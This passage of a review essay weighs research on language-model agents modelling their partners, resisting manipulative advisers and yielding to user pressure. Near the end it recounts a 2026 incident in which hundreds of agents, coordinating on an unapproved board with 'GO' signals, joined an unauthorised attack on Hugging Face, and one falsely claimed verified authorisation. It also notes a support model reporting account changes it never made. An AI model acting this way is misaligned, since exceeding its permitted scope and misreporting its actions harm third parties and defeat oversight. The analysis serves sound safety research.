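The gap is small, and De Weerd and Verheij suspect that 50 consecutive games may have been too few for the detailed record to become useful. Their suspicion is plausible because each game contains only four real choices, since the last token is forced, so 50 games provide 200 observations for 605 situations. The buyer has the same problem when it splits eleven orders into narrow categories. The second-order agent also kept a simple record of its own, so the match was between a detailed record and a simple record with a mental model added.

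Further experiments for the 2013 paper gave different results in simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent seemed to gain more from remembering its opponent's past behaviour than from representing the opponent's mental states, but in Limited Bidding, theory of mind seemed to bring benefits that memory didn't.

Whether modelling another agent's mind improves decisions may depend on how often circumstances change. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) studied this with Colored Trails, a game in which two players compete to trade with a third. Each player moves across a board of coloured tiles towards a goal and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each tile short of it, and earns 5 for each unused chip. The two competitors make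 their offers at the same time, and the third player accepts the one that helps it more or rejects both.

When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, theory of mind brought little benefit, because an agent that keeps a record of past offers can learn which ones succeed. When these features changed, agents with theory of mind scored higher. The old record is little help on a new board, but an agent that knows the third player wants to reach its goal can still work out which offers that player will accept.

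A supplier's delivery record should likewise be enough to predict its deliveries while the supplier ships the same parts by the same route every month, but not when another customer bids for those parts for the first time.

The players in Colored Trails, however, could all see each other's goals and chips, so they only had to predict actions from known goals. The buyer has to infer the supplier's goals first and may get them wrong. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much theory of mind would help the buyer.

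### Ratings of warmth and competence

Language-model agents can usually see the history of an interaction, but writing down what it shows about their partner may still help them. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using a method that needs no extra training. After each interaction, the agent receives a summary of goals, actions, messages and outcomes. It then rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and notes its evidence. Four traits concern warmth, such as honesty and willingness to share information, and four concern competence, such as reliability. The agent sees these ratings when it makes its next decision.

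The ratings describe lasting dispositions, not passing beliefs. They would distinguish a careless supplier (low competence) from one that diverts goods (low warmth), but they wouldn't show that the supplier is mistaken about when the port reopens.

The first test used two games over 50 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can gain by exploiting the other. In the Stag Hunt, a player can take a safe reward alone or try for a larger one that requires both players to cooperate. The opponents were scripts with fixed probabilities of choosing to cooperate (warmth) and of carrying out the chosen action (competence). The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The baseline agent saw the same history and had to reason about it before acting, but didn't write ratings.

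In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls as false alarms or misses increase. Each cell gives the result without ratings, then with them.

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the opponent is cooperative (F1) | 0.43 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| Judging whether it is competent (F1) | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Choosing the best action (F1) | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.75 |
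| Shortfall from the best possible payoff | 135% → 78% | 65% → 15% |

These gains are large, but they don't show that modelling an opponent's mind works better than keeping a record of its behaviour. Each opponent followed two fixed probabilities, which are exactly what the beta score estimates, and had no beliefs or plans to model. In the harder version of the games, a cooperative opponent cooperated 85 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, an agent that counted moves and went with the majority would recognise such an opponent about 99 per cent of the time. The agents with ratings reached an F1 of only 0.49 for cooperativeness in that version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.80 in the Stag Hunt. The two measures aren't identical, but a counting agent would have been a strong baseline, and the main experiments didn't include one.

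The second test used four scenarios from MultiAgentBench, a set of tasks for groups of agents. Agents wrote code together, drafted a research proposal, bargained as buyers and sellers, or played Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies through discussion. The baseline agents followed chain-of-thought prompts, with reasoning steps designed for each task. Abdurahman and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times and report that task performance improved by 3 to 29 per cent. The table gives the scores, with separate coding scores for agents working as equals and agents working under a planner.

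| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini, no ratings | With its own ratings | With Qwen's ratings | Qwen3-8B, no ratings | With its own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 25.3 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 55.8 |
| Bargaining | 57.2 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Coding as equals | 51.2 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Coding under a planner | 45.8 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| Research | 69.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 62.8 | 70.0 |

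The 29 per cent figure is Qwen's gain in Werewolf. When agents used their own ratings, scores rose in seven of the ten comparisons and fell slightly in three, so the reported range leaves out some cases. Scores changed very little in bargaining, the scenario closest to the buyer's. GPT-4o-mini's coordination score in bargaining also fell, from 77.5 to 70.1, when it used its own ratings.

The content of the ratings matters. GPT-4o-mini rated nearly everyone favourably outside the coding tasks, and its ratings helped less than Qwen's, which distinguished more sharply between partners. In Werewolf, agents rated villagers 0.75 points higher than werewolves for trustworthiness, and a high rating for malice made a player more likely to be voted out. These results are evidence that adding just any text to the prompt would not have had the same effect. But a short table of each partner's successes,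 failures and broken promises might have worked as well.

Cost is a smaller issue. In the scenarios with the most communication, the ratings nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed, partly because the agents talked to each other more. This added 1 to 13 cents per run.

### Probabilities for a partner's intentions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to how the buyer weighs whether a supplier is blocked, careless or diverting. At the start of a conversation, a language model lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a probability. After each remark, it estimates how likely the remark would be under each intention and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The agent receives the updated probabilities before it replies.

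The agent also calculates how sure it is:

confidence = 1 − H / log k

Here k is the number of possible intentions and H is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when they are all equal. Confidence is therefore 0 in that case and 1 when the agent is certain. After hearing about the port, the buyer assigned probabilities of 43 per cent to a blocked supplier, 7 per cent to a careless one and 50 per cent to a diverting one, so its confidence was only 0.18. At low confidence the agent is supposed to ask questions, and at high confidence it acts on the most likely intention.

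The experiment used SOTOPIA, a collection of 90 social scenarios in which two agents with private goals talk to each other. Qwen2.5-7B was the agent under test, and GPT-4o played its partner. GPT-4o also scored the conversations on seven aspects, including reaching one's goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. One version of Qwen2.5-7B received the partner's true intention at every turn.

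| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, 14 hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| With estimated intentions | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| With the true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 8.19 | 3.76 | 6.97 |

Xia and colleagues report an overall improvement of 9.0 per cent, although the figures in the table give about 10. They emphasise that the estimates produced a better overall score than the truth did, and attribute this to uncertainty, which leads the agent to explore.

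Much of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's greater ability rather than from modelling intentions. GPT-4o produced the intentions and the likelihoods, so the small model used output from a much stronger model at every turn. GPT-4o alone outscored every version of the small model. A fair test would have either given the baseline agent GPT-4o's suggestions too, without mentioning intentions, or had the small model estimate the intentions and likelihoods itself.

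The comparison with the true intention is also less surprising than it looks. The agent scored higher on reaching its goal when it had the other agent's true intention than when it used estimates. The estimating agent also had instructions to ask questions when unsure, which could raise its score for gaining knowledge even if its estimates were poor. In the hard scenarios, the estimates improved the goal score by only 0.03.

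In this experiment, the probabilities start afresh from the scenario and follow a single conversation. The agent has no past conduct to count, so the experiment could hardly have tested an agent that judges others by their record. The result therefore applies more to a buyer's first dealings with a new supplier than to later orders.

### Theory of mind combined with internal beliefs

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests whether an agent gains more by modelling its partners or by organising its own beliefs. Three agents supply a small city with food, medicine and security. Each controls one resource, carries a limited amount and can move only between neighbouring districts. Each district starts with a health of 100 and loses 5 or 10 points a turn when its supplies run low. Each agent gets up to seven turns, and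 the final health of the districts is the score.

In one configuration, before acting, the agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. In another, they wrote down their own view of the situation, and a logic program checked it for contradictions. If the program found one, the agent could try again up to three times. The remaining configurations used both methods or neither.

| Model | Effect |
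|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High scores in every configuration |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High scores, comparable to GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4o-mini | Intermediate scores that fluctuated between configurations |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lowest scores overall, but better with theory of mind and internal beliefs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best with theory of mind alone, worse when internal beliefs were added |

Kostka and Chudziak conclude that these methods don't help every model, and that weaker models could benefit the most. They also report that weaker models often predicted their partners wrongly and then failed to coordinate. Both can be true if correct predictions help and wrong ones harm, which would also explain why some models' results became more variable. The paper reports no formal significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

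GPT-4o had little room to improve, since it scored highly without any help. The task also made theory of mind less necessary than it would be for a buyer. The agents had fixed, known roles, shared a goal and wrote their plans in a shared memory, so they could mostly read what their partners would do. None of them had a reason to mislead the others.

The agents tested in these language-model experiments all ran on models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Abdurahman and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which ratings still helped larger models. But if GPT-4o is representative, strong models may already do much of this reasoning without being told to.

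### Knowing and acting

Many tests of theory of mind measure whether a model can tell what a character in a story believes. A buyer also has to use that understanding to choose well, and an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. In the Stag Hunt, agents without ratings judged their opponent's competence well, with an F1 of 0.85, but scored only 0.20 on choosing the best action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they scored only 0.43 on judging whether the opponent was cooperative, but 0.71 on their choices. Defecting is the better choice in the standard version of that game whatever the other player is like, so an agent can often choose correctly without understanding the other player.

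Interlocutor awareness is a model's ability to recognise which model it is dealing with. Choi, Li and colleagues tested it in 2025 and found that models could often identify models from their own family and from prominent families such as GPT and Claude. A buyer that recognised the supplier's model could look up, instead of guessing, how often that model discloses its real reasons. But the buyer still wouldn't learn what this particular supplier believes or wants.

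Decrypto, a benchmark that Lupu, Willi and Foerster introduced in 2025, requires models to use what they know about other players. One player gives hints about secret words to a partner who knows the words, while an eavesdropper who doesn't know them tries to work out the hints. The hint-giver has to keep track of what each of them knows, so that only the partner understands. The language models tested played worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare word meanings. On classic psychological tests adapted to the game, the reasoning models of the time did worse than some older models.

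In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested whether models could persuade a target to choose a particular policy by deciding which facts to reveal. Against a programmed target, the models did well when they were told what the target knew and valued, but badly when they had to find this out for themselves. Against human targets, however, they persuaded better than people did. Successful persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood its target, since the model may simply argue well.

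The buyer's situation is closer to the harder version of this task, because nobody tells the buyer what the supplier knows and values. A language model that gives excellent answers about a supplier in a story may still fail to ask a real supplier about the other market.

### A mental model against a good record

None of the three experiments with language-model agents compares a mental model with a record of counts drawn from the same history. The detailed record in Limited Bidding comes closest, but the agents there were simple programs that never explained anything to each other.

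The choice of record matters a great deal in such a comparison. Suppose an on-time order earns the buyer 10 more than buying elsewhere, and a late one 15 less. The buyer should then order only if the chance of on-time delivery is above 0.60. The buyer's record puts that chance at 0.77 overall, but at 0.89 in quiet periods and 0.50 in busy ones. A buyer that uses only the overall figure will therefore order in busy periods too, when buying elsewhere would be better on average.

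In the mental model, the latest probabilities that the supplier is blocked, careless or diverting goods are 43, 7 and 50 per cent. Suppose a blocked supplier delivers the next order on time with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.7. A diverting supplier does so with probability 0.95 in a quiet period, but only 0.2 when another customer is bidding for the goods.

| Method | Chance of punctual delivery, quiet | Expected gain | Chance of punctual delivery, busy | Expected gain |
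|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Record split by period | 0.89 | 7.2 | 0.50 | −2.5 |
| Mental model | 0.93 | 8.3 | 0.56 | −1.1 |

The split record leads the buyer to the same decisions as the mental model, with much less computation. Both improve on the single score because they lead the buyer not to order in a busy period. An experiment that used only the single score as its baseline would therefore credit theory of mind with a benefit that two columns of counts can provide.

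The mental model has an advantage over the split record before the first busy period. The split record starts at 0.5 for every supplier, so a buyer using it would turn all of them away, including one it has good reason to think loyal.

To settle the question, experimenters could extend the simulated market in which they cause the delays themselves. They would set up blocked, careless and diverting suppliers that are late equally often, so that a single score can't separate them. Buyers running on the same language model, with the same history and the same limit on the amount of text, would then receive one of the following:

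1. The history alone.
2. The history and a set of scores, split by circumstances.
3. The history and an estimate of the supplier's beliefs, goals and competence.
4. The history, the scores and the estimate.
5. The history and the supplier's true goals.

After a period of ordinary trading, the experimenters would introduce a new event, such as a rival customer offering twice the price. They would compare the buyers' profits, minus the cost of computation, before and after the event. They would also repeat the experiment without the suppliers' explanations to find out how much of any advantage comes from interpreting them.

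The evidence from Colored Trails suggests that the third group should do no better than the second until the rival appears, and better afterwards. The fifth group's results show how much buyers can gain from knowing a supplier's goals. If the fifth group earns clearly more than the second but the third doesn't, buyers in the third group are inferring the wrong goals. If even the fifth group earns no more than the second, either the goals don't matter in that market or the buyers aren't acting on what they know.

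## Do agents act on what they infer about an adviser?

A buyer can work out that a commission makes the supplier's recommendation of forwarder A very weak evidence, and still book A. Experiments suggest that language models are better at judging advice than at acting on their judgements.

### Incentives in tests and in advertisements

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models take a speaker's incentives into account. According to *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), the models could be as vigilant as an ideal reasoner in controlled settings, but became less vigilant in more realistic tasks, such as judging online advertising text. One possible reason is that advertisements seldom state what the seller stands to gain, so a model has to identify the incentive itself before it can allow for it.

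Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, report a similar pattern for teaching. They adapted Watson and Morgan's online task to translation. A teacher either deliberately corrects a student or accidentally reveals their own attempt, and a language model in the student's place rates how much this changes its confidence. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported a smaller change after the deliberate correction. Vigilance predicts this, since an accidental reveal can't be intended to mislead, although a student who distrusts corrections won't learn much. A prompt that told the models to consider the teacher's intentions and payoffs brought their judgements close to people's, with a correlation of 0.958. It also helped on real teaching material, where the models did worse without it. This evidence is weak because the models are old, the prompt told them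 what to look for, and the paper has broken citations and many references to unrelated work. The models also only reported their confidence and had no task to complete.

### Three tasks and an adviser with a hidden aim

Robinson and colleagues gave six models a task to complete and an adviser to listen to. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. There were three kinds of task:

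- In Web Navigation (4 cases), the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. It fails if it reaches a page with a virus or runs out of moves.
- In Online Commerce (10 cases), the agent picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a scam.
- In Code Merging (10 cases), the agent chooses which of four proposed changes to add to a program. Only one of them repairs a security flaw.

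GPT-5 played the adviser and received the right answer and an aim hidden from the agent. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer, while a harmful one argued against it or, in the shopping task, for a particular bad deal. Each message gave reasons in one or two sentences. For a classic car, the helpful adviser recommended a listing with well-documented repairs and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The harmful adviser praised the same convertible as rust-free and half the price of the others. The agent was told only that the suggestion came from another player.

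| Task | Success without advice | With harmful advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online Commerce | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code Merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

On average, harmful advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Agents with a harmful adviser chose the best listing less than 25 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected from picking at random. They had enough information to score 71 per cent on their own, so they could have avoided the whole loss by ignoring the adviser.

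The task sets are very small. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75 per cent to zero in Web Navigation, the largest drop of any model, but with four cases that is only about three games. The averages also weight each kind of task equally, so one web game counts as much as two and a half listings. If every case counts equally, the loss is about 38 points and the gain about 24, so the main result doesn't depend on the weighting.

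The comparisons between models are much less certain. Robinson and colleagues conclude that how well a model performs alone is largely unrelated to how well it resists bad advice, because the correlation was only 0.28. But with 18 pairs of scores, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.66.

The adviser also knew the right answer, so its helpful advice was always correct and its harmful advice always pointed away from the best choice. The experiment therefore varied the adviser's benevolence but kept its competence perfect. A real supplier may recommend the wrong forwarder in good faith, and its best advice will be worth less than GPT-5's.

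Based on the averages in the table, an agent that listens to a stranger does better than one that ignores all advice if more than 67 per cent of advisers are helpful. The agents had no information about that share, but they could tell a good deal from the advice itself.

### Rating an action and choosing it

To test whether the agents recognised bad advice, Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (goes completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for harmful advisers' recommendations and 0.54 for helpful advisers'. Every model rated the helpful advisers' recommendations higher. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated them most clearly, at −0.65 and 0.89, and it also lost the least to harmful advice.

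Robinson and colleagues infer that the agents fail because of naive trust, not an inability to evaluate. They suggest that the cause may be training on human feedback, which can reward models for agreeing with people, but they didn't test this.

A simpler possibility is that the agents never judged the advice, though they were capable of it, rather than that they trusted the adviser. They had to answer with a single letter or number and no explanation, and nobody asked them to evaluate the advice first. If so, the remedy would be to make the agent evaluate the advice before it chooses.

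The ratings also concern the action, not the adviser. A model can rate a $40,000 convertible as a bad buy without inferring why somebody recommended it. The experiment therefore shows that agents follow advice they could have recognised as bad. This is similar to following an adviser they know to be dishonest, but not the same. To test that, experimenters could ask the agent to state what it thinks the adviser wants, then have it choose with that statement still in its context.

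### A procedure for updating the adviser's value

Robinson and colleagues propose what they call a vigilance harness, a program around the model that makes the judgement explicit and then acts on it. It keeps a number λ between 0 and 1 for how useful the adviser is, starting at 0.5, and a fixed number τ for how often the agent succeeds on its own. For each decision, it takes the following steps:

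1. The model reads the advice and extracts the recommended action, such as "book forwarder A".
2. In a separate session that doesn't contain the advice, the model rates this action. The rating is v, from −1 to 1.
3. The program converts the rating into two likelihoods, (1 + v)/2 for a helpful adviser and (1 − v)/2 for a harmful one.
4. It applies Bayes' rule to get the probability P that the adviser is helpful:

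P = λ(1 + v)/2 ÷ [λ(1 + v)/2 + (1 − λ)(1 − v)/2]

5. It moves λ part of the way towards this probability, and further when the rating is more extreme:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ), with α = 0.5

6. In another separate session, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.
7. The program gives the agent's own choice a weight of τ and the recommended action a weight of λ, and takes the action with the greater weight.

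If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ. Suppose the buyer would have booked forwarder B and chooses well 70 per cent of the time on its own, so τ is 0.7. The table shows what the buyer does after the supplier's first piece of advice.

| Buyer's rating of booking A | λ after the advice | Forwarder booked |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | B |
| −0.6 | 0.41 | B |
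| 0 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | A |
| 1 | 0.75 | A |

A single message can't move λ below 0.25 or above 0.75. An agent with τ set to 0.8 therefore never follows a new adviser that disagrees with it, while an agent with τ set to 0.2 always does. The published results closely match this. In the shopping and coding tasks, where each case is a single decision, agents with τ at 0.2 scored zero with harmful advisers and 100 per cent with helpful ones. Agents with τ at 0.8 scored between 67 and 70 per cent with either kind of adviser.

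### What the procedure gains and loses

In the main test, Robinson and colleagues set τ to an estimate of each model's success rate without advice. They also tried a plain warning, in which they told the agent that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The last column of the table assumes that half of all advisers are harmful.

| Agent | Harmful advice | Helpful advice | Half of each |
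|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71% |
| Gets advice and no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% | 61% |
| Also gets a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62% |
| Uses the procedure | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70% |

The procedure removes most of the damage from harmful advice, but partly by making agents ignore advice in general, so most of the benefit of good advice is lost too. A helpful adviser now improves success by only 2.7 points over no advice, compared with 19.9 before. The abstract's claim that the procedure retains the benefit of positive influence is therefore hard to accept. On these averages, the procedure beats both ignoring everybody and listening to everybody only when about 61 to 68 per cent of advisers are helpful. The warning is never the best of the four options.

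The results look better if τ is instead set to 0.5. The agent then follows a new adviser exactly when its own rating of the recommended action is positive.

| Setting | Commerce, harmful | Commerce, helpful | Code, harmful | Code, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no protection | 21.7% | 91.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Procedure, τ = 0.5 | 58.3% | 93.3% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Procedure, τ = success rate alone | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |

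In both tasks, agents that acted on their own ratings did better than unprotected agents, by a lot with harmful advisers and slightly with helpful ones. This is the study's clearest evidence that models fail to use judgements they can make. With equal numbers of helpful and harmful advisers, acting on ratings would also beat ignoring advice by 8 to 11 points.

Robinson and colleagues nevertheless recommend setting τ to the agent's real success rate, because that works best on average over all three tasks. The average depends heavily on the four web games, where success with helpful advice fell to 33.3 per cent at τ = 0.5. In those games, the models rated even the correct links only 0.05 on average, perhaps because nearly every site looked dangerous. The procedure can only be as good as the ratings it uses. In an additional test with ten box-pushing puzzles, the models were worse at recognising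 bad moves, and the plain warning protected them better than the procedure did.

The procedure also withholds the adviser's reasons from the session that rates the action. This protects the rating from persuasive language, and it did little harm in these tasks because the agent could already see the listings or the code. But the procedure fails when the adviser knows something the agent can't see. If a van hid the pedestrian from Car B, for example, Car B would rate braking as pointless and lower its opinion of Car A.

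The other weakness is that a supplier can build up trust and then exploit it. Three recommendations that the buyer rates at 0.9 raise λ to 0.90. If the buyer rates the fourth at −0.6, λ falls only to 0.84, which is still above 0.7. The buyer would follow advice it has just rated as bad, because the rating affects the decision only through λ. A buyer could prevent this by also refusing any recommended action it rates negatively. The experiments couldn't reveal the problem, because each adviser was either helpful or harmful throughout.

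### Accepting corrections and resisting manipulation

Robinson's warning made agents reject good advice along with bad, and an agent that rejects more advice is not necessarily more vigilant. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measures vigilance separately from the tendency to reject advice. The study tested seven models on questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then pressed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The user gave no arguments, and only disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or named a textbook.

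Let H be the share of cases in which the model gives in when the user is right, and F the share in which it gives in when the user is wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how much more often the model gives in to a correction than to a manipulation. Bias, c, measures its general tendency not to give in and is negative for a model that gives in often.

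Suppose one buyer accepts 95 per cent of valid corrections and 90 per cent of false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.36 and a c of −1.46. A more cautious buyer accepts 60 per cent of valid corrections and 10 per cent of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. The cautious buyer rejects more valid corrections, but it is much better at telling them from false ones.

The two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, gave up a correct answer in at most 25 per cent of conversations, and their d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models did so in 53 to 81 per cent of conversations and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55 to 97 per cent, and their d′ was always below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B yielded to the user at least 96 per cent of the time, whether the user was right or wrong, so it would have had an excellent score on a test that counted only accepted corrections. A neutral request to check the answer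 changed far fewer answers, so these models were reacting to the pressure and not just reconsidering.

Five of the seven models were more likely to give in when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Naming a textbook also made four of them worse at telling corrections from manipulation. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could identify the real ones could have used them to tell the two apart better. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. A supplier would therefore probably mislead a buyer more easily by citing a harbour bulletin than by insisting.

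Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to change an answer only if the change survives re-examination or rests on something checkable. When a user claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama abandoned correct answers from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99 to 38 per cent. Llama did get better at telling valid corrections from invalid ones under some kinds of pressure, though partly because it had previously given in to nearly everyone. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but got no better at telling when it should, and Ministral 3B hardly changed. Telling an agent to be careful mainly makes it harder to persuade, which fits what Robinson and colleagues found with their warning.

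The models behaved very differently when they had a rule to follow. In a further test, they worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven made no unauthorised changes in 960 conversations each without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98 per cent of the legitimate requests. Llama and DeepSeek were among the five, even though they had given up many correct answers earlier. Ministral 3B made 58 unauthorised changes, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B seldom broke the rule, but it refused half of the legitimate requests, and in a fifth of them it reported a change it hadn't made.

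The support agents didn't need to judge the user's character, because the system message settled the matter and the user couldn't alter it. A buyer could use a similar rule, such as paying only when its own warehouse confirms delivery, but it has no such confirmation when choosing which forwarder to book. The support agents' rule was also simple, and the researchers kept only scenarios that a model handled correctly without pressure, except for Ministral 8B, which handled none correctly. The pressure came from simulated users, and models may have learned to defer to users more than they would to another company's agent.

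### A "GO" message between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents exchanged messages on an unapproved shared board, and several hundred joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Robinson and colleagues open their paper with one of these agents. It reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and that its task didn't extend to Hugging Face. After another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set an artificial six-minute deadline, the first agent reasoned "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran the unauthorised code. Robinson and colleagues attribute the quotation to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

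This looks like a clear case of an agent that judges correctly and then acts against its judgement. But one exchange can't show that the message caused the action, because the agent might have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the agent from the same point without the message. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does support the general claim that such messages mattered. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages that led other models to deviate from their goals. OpenAI now plans to train its models to withstand misleading messages on unverified channels.

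In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents had developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and GO to coordinate their work, and often obeyed them. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. Another hesitated over an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, but apparently went ahead after a fellow agent urged it to "please honor commit".

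These findings don't fit Robinson's account of the incident as a whole, in which a few "maliciously-aligned agents" persuaded the others. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group find ways of cheating the test and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents handed out assignments and pressured others, but they mostly shared the aims of the agents they were directing.

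A message can therefore be unsafe to follow even when the adviser is benevolent. The agent that wrote "GO" may have been competent and wished its peer well, and a receiver that checked only those qualities would have found nothing wrong. But the harm fell on a third party, and the sender had no right to give permission, because an agent can't authorise another to do what the people running the test haven't allowed.

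The agents eventually noticed a narrower problem, that anyone could post on the board under any name. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. One agent wondered whether to verify a signature, apparently didn't, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. Even a valid signature would have shown only which agent sent the message. Similarly, a signed message from the supplier saying "payment approved" can prove that the supplier sent it, but the buyer still needs its own owner's approval before it pays.

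## What follow-up questions can reveal

If the buyer can't decide based on "the port was closed", it can ask the supplier another question. Asking takes little effort, but a supplier that made up its first answer can make up the next one too. As with the first answer, the buyer learns nothing from the second if every kind of supplier would give it.

### Why, why not, and why this instead of that

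A supplier explaining why parts were late can choose among several true facts. The buyer can narrow the choice by asking why this happened instead of what it had expected. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) works out how a BDI agent should answer such a question.

His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get free coffee from the kitchen, visit a colleague, Ann, who has a machine in her office, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, it has six reasons. It wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card of its own, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the only reasons left are that it had its own card and preferred to use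 it. The other four apply equally to both cards.

Sometimes the asker has an alternative in mind but doesn't name it. The agent then works out what else it could have done at that point and keeps every reason that is relevant to any of those alternatives.

The buyer might ask, "Why did you wait for the port to reopen instead of sending the parts by road?" A blocked supplier can look up its reason, such as the price of a lorry. A diverting supplier never waited for the port, so it has to invent a reason.

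Winikoff also tested the answers on people and found some evidence that participants preferred the shorter ones and trusted the system more after reading them. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than no explanation. These results don't show whether participants' trust was warranted.

### Questions for a witness

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated testimony as a reason to accept a claim provisionally, and attached five critical questions that can defeat it.

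| Critical question | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|
| Is the account consistent with itself? | Ask the supplier for dates and compare them |
| Does it fit the known facts? | Read the harbour authority's announcements |
| Does it fit what other witnesses report independently? | Ask the forwarder where the parts were |
| Is the witness biased? | Find out what the supplier could have earned elsewhere |
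| How plausible is the claim? | Look up how often the port closes |

Only the first of these requires another answer from the supplier. The agent should test whether the closure delayed this order, since "the port was closed" could pass all five questions without explaining the delay.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

A chain of questions can also show where two agents' accounts diverge. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, set out rules for a conversation about what a BDI agent's program did. Each party starts with its own version of the program's log. The rules are mainly meant for a human talking with the agent, but they also work for two programs.

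Suppose the port reopened on Tuesday, but the supplier kept the parts in its warehouse on Wednesday. The conversation might go as follows:

1. The buyer asks why the supplier held the parts on Wednesday. The supplier could deny that it did, which would end the conversation. Instead, it names the plan it was following, which was to hold goods while the port is closed.
2. The buyer could accept this, reply that it knows of no such plan, or claim that the supplier was following a different one. It asks why the supplier chose this plan.
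3. The supplier answers that it believed from Monday to Wednesday that the port was closed.
4. The buyer denies that the supplier still believed this on Wednesday.
5. The supplier asks why it would have stopped believing it.
6. The buyer answers that the supplier received the harbour's reopening notice on Tuesday.

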